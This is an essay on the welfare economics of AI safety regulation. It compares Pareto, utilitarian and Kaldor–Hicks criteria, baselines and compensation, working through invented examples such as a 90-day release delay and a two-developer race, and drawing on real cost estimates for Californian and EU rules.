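# When AI Safety Measures Leave Some Parties Worse Off: Aggregate Welfare, Pareto Improvement and Compensation

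## The question and the criteria that answer it

AI safety measures are rules and practices that lower the chance of an AI system doing serious harm because someone misuses it or people lose control of it. Nearly all of them burden someone, and often not the people who benefit most. A rule that makes a whole population slightly safer may cost one company billions of dollars and delay a product its customers want.

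On one view, such a rule is justified if its total gains exceed its total losses. On a stricter view, nobody may end up worse off than they would have been without the rule, so anyone who stands to lose must first receive compensation. The same rule can therefore be justified on the first view but not on the second. Both views have a long history in moral philosophy and in welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges policies by their effect on people's well-being.

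### Who pays for which measure

Release delays are the simplest case. A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales and, in a fast-moving market, part of its lead. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic published on techtrenches.dev, the company told investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. The piece also quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that holding back one model for four months probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These losses are hard to see from outside. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, but some index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost. Users also lose whatever a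 new model would have done for them while its release is delayed.

Under a licensing rule, a developer needs a public body's permission to release a model. Amodei has proposed something close to this, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his plan for compulsory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A developer whose model passes loses only time and the money spent on testing, but one whose model fails cannot release it, at least until it fixes the fault. Testing also has fixed costs, which burden small firms more than large ones.

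Disclosure duties usually burden companies less. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several US states already require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices. Companies have to spend staff time on this and, where they must disclose more, give up some secrecy. Some laboratories have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the blogger thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are not providing all of it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

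Compute limits restrict the computing power that a developer or a country can use. Export controls on chips are one form, in which the losing party is a state. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's support for keeping advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's developers lose computing power, and chipmakers outside China lose a market. An American cost-benefit analysis will leave out the losses to China and its developers unless the analyst decides to count foreigners.

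Finally, access restrictions let some people use a model and keep others out. Anthropic has held some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) improve, as techtrenches.dev also reports. Most of the people who have to wait presumably mean no harm.

A *burdened party* is a developer, user or state that a measure leaves worse off overall. A user who loses $150 from a delay but gains safety worth $200 to them is therefore not a burdened party. An appraiser measures these gains and losses against a comparison situation, the *baseline*. Kasy (2024) argues in *The Political Economy of AI* that AI systems almost always create winners and losers, so anyone judging a proposed regulation has to set out each person's gain or loss and then say openly how to combine them. The criteria below differ in how they combine these gains and losses.

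### Three ways to judge a change

A *Pareto improvement*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If *uᵢ(x)* is the well-being of person *i* in situation *x*, then moving from *x* to *y* is a Pareto improvement when *uᵢ(y)* ≥ *uᵢ(x)* for every person and *uᵢ(y)* > *uᵢ(x)* for at least one. The definition compares each person's well-being in *y* only with their own well-being in *x*, not with anyone else's.

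The Pareto criterion often cannot rank two situations. If a change helps a million people and hurts one, it is not a Pareto improvement, but neither is reversing it, since that would hurt the million. The criterion therefore rules out a safety rule that leaves someone worse off only if we also assume that a government should not act unless the change is a Pareto improvement. That assumption favours whatever situation is chosen as the baseline, and it needs its own defence.

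The *utilitarian sum* is the total of everyone's well-being, *u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ*, with each unit counting equally no matter who enjoys it. A change passes if the total goes up, so the criterion always gives an answer. This requires that well-being can be measured and compared between people. Nineteenth-century utilitarians thought that in principle it could be, much like weight. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, most twentieth-century economists gave up the idea, mainly because nobody had found a generally accepted way to do the measuring.

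The *Kaldor–Hicks test* tries to reach a verdict without that measurement. A change passes if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. In practice the appraiser works in money. For each gainer, one asks for the most that person would give up to get the change, their *willingness to pay*. For each loser, one asks for the least that person would take to put up with it, their *willingness to accept*. If the first total exceeds the second, the change passes. Another name for it is the potential Pareto improvement test, since the payments, if anyone made them, would turn the change into a Pareto improvement. (The test can contradict itself when a change shifts relative prices.)

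A change can produce a net gain in money but a net loss in well-being. Suppose Adam gains $3 from a change and Eve loses $1. Adam could repay Eve and keep $2, so the change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. But suppose Eve is poor and a dollar does four times as much for her as for Adam. If we count each of Adam's dollars as one unit of well-being, the total changes by 3 − 4 = −1, so the change fails the utilitarian test. It is a Pareto improvement only if Adam actually pays Eve the dollar.

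### Why economists wanted a test without comparisons

The Kaldor–Hicks test came out of an argument in the 1930s about what economists could claim on scientific grounds. Earlier writers, including Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, were willing to add up people's satisfactions and recommend policies based on the total. Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, objected that no observation could show that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. One might well believe that it does, he argued, but that belief was an ethical assumption that economic science could not supply.

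Later writers often portray Robbins as more extreme than he was. Mises Wire points out that he did not dismiss comparisons between people as meaningless. In a 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997), he called the practical implications of their disagreement "very slender". Robbins was concerned about the status of the comparisons, and he and Harrod did disagree about that.

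Harrod's example was the repeal in 1846 of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but cost landowners money. Harrod thought an economist could say that the country had gained, but only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, and Robbins did not accept that step as science. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* dates the "new welfare economics" from Nicholas Kaldor's short answer to Harrod in 1939, a starting point it describes as somewhat arbitrary. Kaldor argued that economists didn't need to make the comparison. They needed to show only that the rest of the community would still be better off after compensating the landowners in full. Kaldor considered whether to actually compensate them a political question.

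Later the same year, Hicks (1939) built this into a general method in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He argued that if each person has a private scale of preferences, measuring a society's welfare is like taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. Investigators could substitute a thermometer of their own, which Hicks thought appropriate for prophets and social reformers. They could also average the readings, but any average needs weights, and equal weights are only one possible choice. Hicks preferred to look for changes that would count as improvements on every thermometer.

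Taken literally, that would have ruled out almost every reform, because any ordinary reform in a market economy changes some prices, and a price change that helps buyers hurts sellers. So Hicks also accepted any reform that would allow the losers to be compensated and still show a net advantage, whether or not anyone paid the compensation. This creates a difficulty for AI policy, because a change that leaves some people worse off can now pass a test that was appealing because it ruled out such losses.

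Hicks recognized the problem. He wrote that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation, so progress had "accumulated a roll of victims", and he urged economists to consider every reform together with some measure of compensation. But he also held that whether to pay compensation in a given case is a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict and no principle could be generally accepted. So neither he nor Kaldor offered the test as proof that uncompensated losers have no complaint.

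Some economists think their field went too far in moving away from comparisons of welfare between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that much of economics can do without these comparisons, but argues that questions of equality and distribution require them, and defends making them. That seems right for AI safety measures, because a method that ignores distribution leaves out much of what matters in deciding whether one company's shareholders should bear a loss so that everyone else is a little safer.

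### The 90-day rule

An invented example makes the criteria easier to compare. A country of 300 million residents passes a law requiring a developer to wait 90 days before releasing a more powerful AI model. The example's figures are made up, though the length of the wait is loosely based on Amodei's proposal of November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply before a model helps to improve future models, rather than before its release. The baseline for now is release without the wait.

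The leading developer loses $6 billion from the delay. Fifty million residents use its models, and waiting costs each of them $150. Extra testing during the 90 days lowers every resident's risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

To compare that last item with the others, an appraiser needs a money value for it. The usual tool is the *value of a statistical life*, which is the value placed on small reductions in the risk of death, per expected death prevented. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) derives it from what people are willing to pay to reduce risks that could kill them. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This isn't the price of any particular person's life, and few people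 would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

At $10 million, the cut in risk is worth $100 to each resident. Across the country it prevents 3,000 expected deaths, worth $30 billion.

| Party | Cost of the wait | Value of lower risk | Net effect | Net effect with a $34 levy on non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | −$6bn | none counted | −$6bn | 0 |
| 50 million users | −$150 each | +$100 each | −$50 each | 0 |
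| 250 million other residents | 0 | +$100 each | +$100 each | +$66 each |
| Total | −$13.5bn | +$30bn | +$16.5bn | +$16.5bn |

The gains exceed the losses by $16.5 billion, so the rule passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. It also passes the utilitarian test of total well-being, provided that a dollar adds about the same well-being whoever receives it. But it is not a Pareto improvement, because the developer and the users are burdened parties. The users are safer but still end up $50 worse off overall.

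The total is sensitive to the assumed $10 million value of a statistical life, and the Pareto verdict is much less so. The $10 million is a round number, below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for analyses with a base year of 2025. At $14.2 million, each user would lose only $8 and the total would rise to $29.1 billion. In its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), the department also told analysts to try a low value of $5.2 million, which would reduce the total to $2.1 billion. Below $4.5 million, the total turns negative. Users come out ahead above $15 million, but the developer loses $6 billion at any value.

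A levy of $34 on each of the 250 million residents who are not users would raise $8.5 billion, enough to cover the developer's $6 billion loss and the users' combined $2.5 billion loss. The developer and the users would then be exactly as well off as without the rule, and every non-user would still be $66 ahead. The rule and the levy together are therefore a Pareto improvement, at least in terms of people's prospects before anyone knows who would have died. Collecting and paying out the money would also cost something, and Hicks insisted on counting the effects of compensation along with those of the reform. In this example, the administrative costs could reach nearly $66 per non-user and still leave non-users better off.

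The levy leaves the total at $16.5 billion and changes only who has the money. Someone who cares only about the total has no reason to want the payments, but someone who insists on a Pareto improvement will reject the rule unless it includes them.

An appraiser of a real measure would first set the baseline, list who gains and who loses, and check whether everyone gains. If not, the appraiser would add up the gains and losses, in money and in well-being, including the risk of catastrophe. The appraiser would then consider the claims of individuals that a larger total may not outweigh, whether and how to compensate, and, for measures that cross borders, whether the states involved consent.

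## Choosing the baseline and listing who gains and who loses

Whether a measure leaves someone worse off depends on the baseline used for comparison. The 90-day rule costs the developer $6 billion if the baseline is an immediate release. But if the developer never had a right to release the model without the extra testing, it may not have lost anything it was entitled to.

### Three baselines for one rule

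The *no-rule baseline* is a forecast of what would happen if the government did nothing, which may differ from how things stand today. If the developer would have tested for 30 days anyway because its business customers insisted, the rule adds only 60 days, and the appraiser should count only the costs and benefits of those 60 days. Official appraisals generally start from this baseline. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of a set of Californian rules on privacy and automated decisions, and counted only the obligations that went beyond existing law.

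The *entitlement baseline* is the situation in which each party has what it has a right to and no more. A thief who has to return a stolen car is not worse off relative to this baseline. A developer that has to wait for the extra testing is not worse off either, if residents have a right not to be exposed to the model before that testing is done.

The *no-activity baseline* is a world in which nobody carries out the risky activity, here a world without the new model. To use some more invented figures, suppose that releasing the model immediately would earn the developer $30 billion, be worth $1,000 to each of the model's 50 million users, and add 3 in 100,000 to every resident's risk of death. The testing reduces that added risk to 2 in 100,000. At $10 million per expected death, the remaining risk still amounts to a $200 loss for each resident.

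| Party | Rule compared with no rule | Rule compared with entitlements | Rule and model compared with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | −$6bn | 0 | +$24bn |
| 50 million users | −$50 each | 0 | +$650 each |
| 250 million other residents | +$100 each | 0 | −$200 each |
| Total | +$16.5bn | 0 | +$6.5bn |

On the no-rule baseline, the burdened parties are the developer and its users. On the no-activity baseline, the developer and its users are much better off even after the wait, and the burdened parties are the 250 million people who don't use the model but share its risk. On the entitlement baseline, the rule burdens nobody. Not having the rule would need defending instead, because it would leave each non-user $100 short of what they were owed.

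The choice of baseline doesn't affect which option has the larger total. Changing the baseline shifts both options by the same amount, so having the rule beats not having it by $16.5 billion in every column. Against a world without the model, for example, an immediate release comes to −$10 billion and a release after the wait to +$6.5 billion. Someone who cares only about the total can therefore use whichever baseline is easiest to estimate. The choice does matter to anyone who insists that nobody be left worse off, or who is deciding who should pay whom. The $34 levy on non-users made the rule a Pareto improvement over no rule, but on the entitlement baseline it makes 250 million people pay $34 each for safety they were already entitled to.

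Each baseline has a weakness. The no-rule baseline takes whatever a party could have got away with as its starting point. The entitlement baseline avoids that, but it relies on a view about rights that the parties may not share, and the law often doesn't cover new risks. An intermediate view is also possible. If reasonable care already required 30 days of testing, and the developer's losses build up evenly, then only the last 60 days count as a loss, which comes to $4 billion. The developer may also argue that its investors put in their money when immediate release was lawful, but that bears more on compensation than on the baseline. The no-activity baseline works tolerably well for an unreleased model, but applying it to AI as a whole would mean guessing what a world without AI would be like.

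### What people exposed to the risk may be owed

An argument by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, makes most sense against the no-activity baseline. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, may arrive this century. Its arrival would carry some risk of destroying humanity, and everyone would bear that risk, whether or not they took part in developing it or agreed to its development. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Because she shares the danger, they argue, norms of fairness require that she also receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

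Bostrom and his co-authors write for readers with many different values and don't try to prove that fairness matters. They claim only that anyone who gives fairness some weight should want AI development to include compensation or benefit-sharing for everybody it endangers. They leave open how large the share should be.

They then generalise the point into a *Risk Compensation Principle*, under which policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activity puts at risk. The payment is for the probability of harm, so it doesn't depend on whether the harm happens. It matters most where nobody could pay in full afterwards, for example because the victim is dead or whoever caused the harm has too little money or insurance. Both conditions would hold in a large AI disaster.

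In the invented example, every resident still faces $200 worth of risk after the wait, or $60 billion across the country. If the developer had to pay all of it out of profits of $24 billion, it would cancel the release. Yet the release is worth $6.5 billion more than no release, because users get $42.5 billion of value that never reaches the developer. Bostrom and colleagues warn of this problem in a footnote, saying that the principle, if applied carelessly, could deter useful risk-taking, including much experimentation and innovation. Charging people for the harm they do to others without also rewarding the good they do can produce worse incentives than doing neither.

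However, the principle doesn't require the developer to pay the full $60 billion. The developer and users together gain $66.5 billion before counting the risk, so a tax on both could cover that amount and leave them $6.5 billion. The tax would be harder to collect than a charge on one company, but it wouldn't stop a release that does more good than harm.

### Is the developer harming the residents, or the other way round?

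All this assumes that the developer is the one doing the harm. The economist Ronald Coase questioned that kind of assumption in his 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. One of his examples was an English court case from 1879. A doctor had built a consulting room next to a confectioner's kitchen, and then complained that the noise and vibration of the machinery made it impossible to work there. Stopping the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, and there would have been no conflict if either of them had been somewhere else. Coase concluded that harm is reciprocal, so the choice is which of the two harms to allow.

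Coase also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the same arrangement whoever held the legal right. The wait costs the developer and its users $13.5 billion, leaving aside the users' own safety, and is worth $30 billion to residents. If the developer had the right to release at once, residents could pay it and its users to wait and still be better off. If residents had the right to the testing, the developer and users could offer at most $13.5 billion to skip it, and residents would refuse. Either way the wait happens, and the right only determines who bears its cost. (This ignores that people often ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it.) But 300 million people can't bargain with a company. Coase recognised that bargaining is often too costly, and recommended comparing the total effects of the alternatives instead. That comparison again favours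 the rule, but it doesn't settle who should bear the cost.

Under the *polluter-pays principle*, as recommended in 1972 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, polluters bear the cost of the measures that public authorities require to keep the environment in an acceptable state. By analogy, the developer would bear its $6 billion without compensation. The 1972 version didn't clearly require polluters to pay for the pollution that remained, so it would not by itself make the developer owe anyone for the remaining risk.

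Defenders of the principle can accept Coase's point that a conflict takes two parties without accepting that the two are equally responsible. The developer chose the activity, profits from it, knows most about it and can usually reduce the risk most cheaply. Paying it to wait would also encourage other companies to announce risky models so that they could be paid for delaying them. And residents, unlike the doctor who decided to build beside a noisy kitchen, can't avoid the conflict by choosing another location, because a widely available model can affect them anywhere. This last point seems to settle the argument against the developer only where the risk is general, since some victims can protect themselves more cheaply than the developer can protect them. For example, a hospital that leaves a known software flaw unpatched for a year is partly responsible if someone uses an AI model to exploit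 it.

### From a company's loss to people's losses

A company can't be better or worse off in the way a person can, so a loss of $6 billion ultimately falls on people. Shareholders bear part of it, staff bear part through smaller bonuses or fewer jobs, and taxpayers bear part because the company pays less tax. Customers also bear some if prices rise, and how much they bear depends on competition. When a rule raises every competitor's costs, prices tend to go up and customers pay. If the rule affects only one company, its customers can leave, so its owners bear most of the loss. The 90-day rule, as described, affects only one company.

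Tracing the developer's loss to the people who bear it can change who counts as burdened. Suppose $4.5 billion of the loss falls on shareholders, and pension funds spread it evenly across 100 million residents. Each resident loses $45 in savings and gains $100 in safety, so those who don't use the model still gain overall. If one founder instead owns a tenth of the shares, that founder loses $450 million, and no plausible gain in personal safety would make up for it.

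A company's lost profit is also a poor measure of what society loses. Suppose $4 billion of the leading developer's $6 billion loss comes from customers who switch to rival models during the wait, and the rivals earn the same $4 billion. AI companies as a group then lose only $2 billion, and the rule's total gain rises from $16.5 billion to $20.5 billion. The leading developer still loses $6 billion, so the appraiser has to list the rivals as gainers and not just subtract their profits from its loss. Some of the safety benefit disappears if the rivals are less careful, and their gain may not count in a national appraisal if they are abroad.

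The error can go the other way. A model that speeds up drug research helps patients who never pay the developer, and a delay harms them in ways that don't appear in any company's accounts.

Official appraisals tend to be weak at listing who gains and who loses. The economic model that Behnke and colleagues used cancels out business that moves between companies in the same broad industry, and assumes that workers and investment shift fairly easily to other uses. They acknowledge that costs and benefits will generally fall on different people and that individual experiences will vary a good deal. For the final rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* listed the costs passed on to individuals as "Unknown". Figures like these may be good enough for the Kaldor–Hicks test, but they can't show whether a rule is a Pareto improvement.

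### What AI rules are estimated to cost

The Californian rules are a useful example because much of the analysis behind them is public. They deal with privacy and automated decisions, not catastrophe, but several of the duties they impose resemble those in AI safety proposals. For instance, a business must assess the risks before it sells personal data or uses software to make important decisions about people. It must also tell people about the software and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

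Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, describes how the state's economists estimated compliance costs by multiplying hours by wages by the number of businesses. After talking to people in the industry, they assumed that risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would have to do it, so they calculated the total for a quarter, half and all of them, and averaged the results to get $207 million. For the automated-decision rules, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour and estimated a total of $835 million. Later years would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

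Rinehart objects to the averaging and to the assumption that every business will use its own staff. Outside consultants charge about $148 an hour. If all 52,326 businesses paid that rate for the same number of hours, risk assessment would cost about $929 million in the first year, or four and a half times the official figure. His ten-year totals are less useful because his estimate for risk assessment, $4 billion to $7 billion, is roughly nine times the sum of the yearly figures.

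The direct cost of the whole package, including cybersecurity audits, was estimated at $3.5 billion in the first year. CMC (2024), in a critique published by the California Chamber of Commerce, called this far too low, partly because it counted too few businesses and covered only wages and payments to contractors. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the cost, but the direct estimate did cover only those two items. Behnke and colleagues modelled the wider effects separately and found that investment in the state would fall by $31 billion in the first year before recovering.

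The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* lowers the estimated ten-year direct cost of the package from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Risk assessments account for $621 million of the new total and automated-decision rules for $448 million. The agency had narrowed the rules and now expected only 10% of covered businesses to fall under those on automated decisions. It based that 10% on its own "knowledge and expertise", so the final estimate is no less a matter of judgement than the first. The agency says the rules took effect on 1 January 2026.

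Paperwork costs very little under rules aimed only at the largest AI developers. A proposed federal rule would have required them to report to the US Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart reports the department's estimate that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies. Industry groups thought this much too low, but even ten times as many hours, at $400 an hour, would cost $20 million a year. Delaying the release of a leading model by three months could plausibly cost hundreds of times that, and an estimate based on staff hours would leave this cost out.

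European estimates vary even more. The European Commission first estimated that a company would pay at most €10,000 under the EU's AI Act, but later accepted that several costs could be higher (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the often-repeated figure of 17% of a system's total cost to a 2021 estimate, made three years before the Act came into force. That figure is a maximum, and a developer that already documents and tests its systems has less to add.

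AI safety measures can also cost governments money. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* reports that the state's fiscal analysts thought AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, might cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The state's privacy agency estimated its own ongoing costs under its rules at about $129,000 a year. An appraiser who lists only companies and consumers would leave out the taxpayers who pay these costs.

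### Signs of a manipulated baseline

A baseline can be wrong by accident. The Californian documents contain several examples that seem to result more from haste than from dishonesty, and the warning signs are the same for both.

Analysts may measure costs and benefits against different baselines. The California Privacy Protection Agency halved its cost estimate partly by arguing that existing law requires reasonable security, so all businesses should already be following a recognised security framework and would need 30% fewer hours for an audit. This baseline assumes that businesses do what they ought to do. The agency applied it only to the audit hours, but it should also lower the estimated benefits, since businesses that follow a framework have already prevented some cybercrime.

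Changing the years a benefit estimate covers can affect it more than changing the rule. While the agency weakened and delayed its rules, its estimate of their ten-year benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion. Most of the rise probably comes from starting the ten years in 2028 instead of 2027, which drops a first year worth $1.5 billion and adds 2037, worth $111 billion.

The options may also be measured against different baselines. On the agency's official form, the adopted rules cost $4.8 billion and a less stringent alternative costs $7.8 billion. A less stringent rule shouldn't cost more, so the agency probably updated the figures only for its preferred option.

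Percentages can hide a wrong starting figure. Behnke and colleagues described a $6 billion rise in state tax revenue as 0.3%. The California Department of Finance (2024) pointed out that this implied total revenue of about $2 trillion, and that the true share was 2% to 3%.

Sometimes the baseline is a law that has never applied. The Commission estimated that postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. The postponement is now law, and the National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems has moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Compared with the original timetable, businesses save money, but people whom the rules would have protected from August 2026 lose 16 months of protection. An estimate of administrative savings does not count that loss.

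Voluntary practice raises a similar problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the US state laws on frontier AI that passed are modest and mirror what the industry already does. Measured against current practice, they have almost no costs or benefits. But companies can drop a voluntary practice when competition gets tougher, and if they would have done so without the law, its costs and benefits are both larger than they look. An appraiser can make almost any such law look bad by assuming that good practice would continue when counting benefits but lapse when counting costs.

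Finally, a party may shift the baseline in its own favour. A developer can announce an earlier release date to make its loss from a delay look bigger. A government can threaten a ban and then present a licence as a gain for the developer. Similarly, a powerful state can threaten sanctions and then call a treaty an improvement for the state that signs it. The appraiser should measure gains and losses against what would have happened without the announcement or threat.

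## Checking whether everyone gains

After choosing a baseline and listing the parties, the appraiser checks whether any of them loses. If none does, there is nothing to compensate. A company could gain even from a rule that someone has to force it to obey. For example, a company that would never wait on its own may be glad to wait if its rivals have to wait too.

### Two developers in a race

Suppose two developers each have a new model ready and can either test it for 90 days or release it immediately. If both release immediately and nothing goes wrong, each earns $10 billion. Waiting costs a developer $2 billion in lost sales, and if only one waits, the other takes a further $4 billion of its business. (These two losses add up to the $6 billion that waiting cost the leading developer in the earlier example.) Each untested release also costs each developer an average of $2 billion, because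 an accident with either model would scare customers away from both. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars.

| | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 12 |
| A releases at once | A earns 12, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each release an AI system at once or wait until it has been tested. If B waits, A earns $12 billion by releasing at once and $8 billion by waiting. If B releases at once, A earns $6 billion by doing the same and $2 billion by waiting. So A earns $4 billion more by skipping the tests whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip the tests and earn $6 billion each, although they would have earned $8 billion each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that makes both developers wait leaves each of them $2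 billion better off.

A promise to wait wouldn't be enough, because whoever broke it would gain $4 billion, so breaking it would need to carry a fine of more than that. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, makes a similar point about voluntary standards: a group of AI companies may write good ones, but it has no legal power over a company that ignores them. There is a little anecdotal evidence that people in the industry feel stuck this way. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who told a New York Times reporter that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

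Both developers gain because the wait costs each of them $2 billion and saves each $4 billion in expected accident losses. If the wait cost $5 billion, both would be better off without the law. The result also depends on whom the law covers. If it covered only A, A's profit would fall from $6 billion to $2 billion while B's rose to $12 billion. If it covered both, but a developer abroad that it didn't cover took more than $2 billion of business from each during the wait, both would be worse off with the law. This is one reason treaties need wide participation.

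Real races usually have a leader, and a small difference in how the law is drafted can then decide whether it leaves anyone worse off. Suppose A's model is ready first, so that without a law A takes the $4 billion from B, and they earn $10 billion and $2 billion. If each developer has to wait 90 days from the day its own model is ready, A keeps its lead and both are again $2 billion better off. If the law instead sets a single release date for both, A loses its lead and each earns $8 billion, which is $2 billion less for A and $6 billion more for B.

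When only one developer had to wait, each of its users lost $150 from the delay and gained $100 in safety. If testing a second model gives every resident another $100 of safety, those users come out $50 ahead, and on these figures the law burdens nobody. But users of one model can no longer switch to the other during the wait, so the delay may cost them more than $150, and if it costs them more than $200, they would be burdened parties again.

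### A model in which regulation pays both companies

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work together rather than compete. One makes a general-purpose AI system, and the other, a specialist, adapts it for a particular use. They first agree how to split the revenue. Then the maker invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it. Safer products bring in more revenue, but each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

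In the simplest example, revenue equals the safety level of the finished product, and a company that adds an amount *x* of safety pays *x²*. The companies split the revenue equally, so the maker receives only half of the revenue from its own safety work. It stops at 1/4, where a little more safety would cost it as much as it got back. The specialist adds another 1/4 for the same reason. The product's safety is then 1/2, and each company earns ½ × ½ − (¼)² = 3/16.

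Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 1/2 from the maker and 1 from the specialist's finished product. Each company adds 1/2 and earns 1/2 × 1 − (1/2)² = 1/4. Safety doubles, and both companies earn a third more than before.

An informal agreement wouldn't have achieved this outcome, because once the maker had invested 1/2, the specialist would do best by adding only 1/4. The specialist would then earn 5/16 and the maker 1/8, which is less than the maker earned with no agreement. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device. They prove that in games of this kind, whenever both companies get some share of the revenue, some minimums slightly above the levels they would choose themselves leave both better off. The gain disappears if the minimums are too strict. In the equal-split example, both companies earn less than 3/16 once the minimums go above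 3/4 for the maker and 3/2 for the finished product.

A weak rule can also make the product less safe. Suppose the regulator requires 0.49 from the specialist, just below the 0.50 the companies reached without a rule, and nothing from the maker. The maker now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens. If the split stayed equal, the maker would invest nothing and collect 0.245, up from 3/16 (about 0.19). The specialist would do all the safety work and earn about 0.005.

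In the paper's version, the companies foresee this and choose the split that maximises their joint earnings, which gives the maker about 88% of the revenue. The maker then does half of the safety work and earns 0.37, and the specialist earns nothing. Safety still falls to 0.49. The specialist is now a burdened party, and the two companies together earn slightly less than without the rule.

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but with a fixed equal split, the same formulas allow a fall to just above 0.375 if the regulator sets the minimum there. A minimum at or above the level the companies would reach without it can't backfire. Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 versions of the game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist backfired in these versions too, and the rules that helped both companies were aimed about equally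 at the two.

How far this applies to real AI rules depends on whether safer products earn more. If the danger falls mostly on outsiders, customers may not pay to reduce it, and a stricter rule will only cost the companies money. The model also leaves out competing developers and any harm to outsiders. As Laufer and colleagues point out, it offers one explanation of why companies sometimes ask for regulation. But a company may also ask for a rule because it would hurt a competitor more, so the appraiser should check how the rule affects the companies that didn't ask for it.

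### Policies that are meant to cost almost nothing

Winter and Bullock reach a similar conclusion by choosing undemanding policies. Under their strategy, "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They would protect whistleblowers, test models themselves, set voluntary security standards, hire more experts and require companies to report on their models. Winter and Bullock call these "win-win" policies that reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. LawAI's announcement of the essay, *Radical Optionality* (2026), says that other safety measures do meaningfully slow innovation.

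The claim about the burden on companies seems roughly right, though they understate the burden in places. They say that one proposed federal reporting rule would essentially have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year suggests that complying would have taken much more work than that. They also accept that publishing too much could reveal trade secrets, that audits demand more than reports do, and that whistleblower laws may attract some frivolous lawsuits. These burdens are real but small compared with a $6 billion delay.

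Taxpayers bear most of the cost, and Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving how such an important technology arrives would justify the money many times over. That argument is about total welfare, so it doesn't show that each taxpayer gains. Suppose the programme costs $300 million a year, or $1 for each resident of the invented country. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, a resident who pays $1 gains if the programme lowers their yearly risk of death by more than 1 in 10 million. That seems achievable. But someone whose share of the tax is $1,000 would need a reduction of more than 1 in 10,000, which is much less plausible.

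More information makes people safer only if someone acts on it, and that action may well burden a developer. Bullock (2026) concedes that, to a libertarian, building this capacity may look like giving the government a tool and promising that it won't invent reasons to use it. He replies that companies may prefer a government that can regulate competently if the public suddenly demands action. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, the policy writer Dean Ball expresses a related fear that a visible AI danger could panic policymakers into much stricter rules than he thinks necessary.

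An example with invented figures shows how the two arguments compare. If there is a 10% chance of a crisis in which an unprepared government imposes a rule costing a developer $6 billion, the expected cost is $600 million. If a prepared government would impose a better rule costing $2 billion, the expected cost falls to $200 million, and the developer gains $400 million, less the cost of filling in reports. But if having the capacity makes the government more than three times as likely to regulate, the developer loses. Radical optionality is therefore a plausible Pareto improvement for developers, but not a guaranteed one. It also doesn't help with harder choices such as a compulsory delay or a licence, the measures most likely to leave someone worse off.

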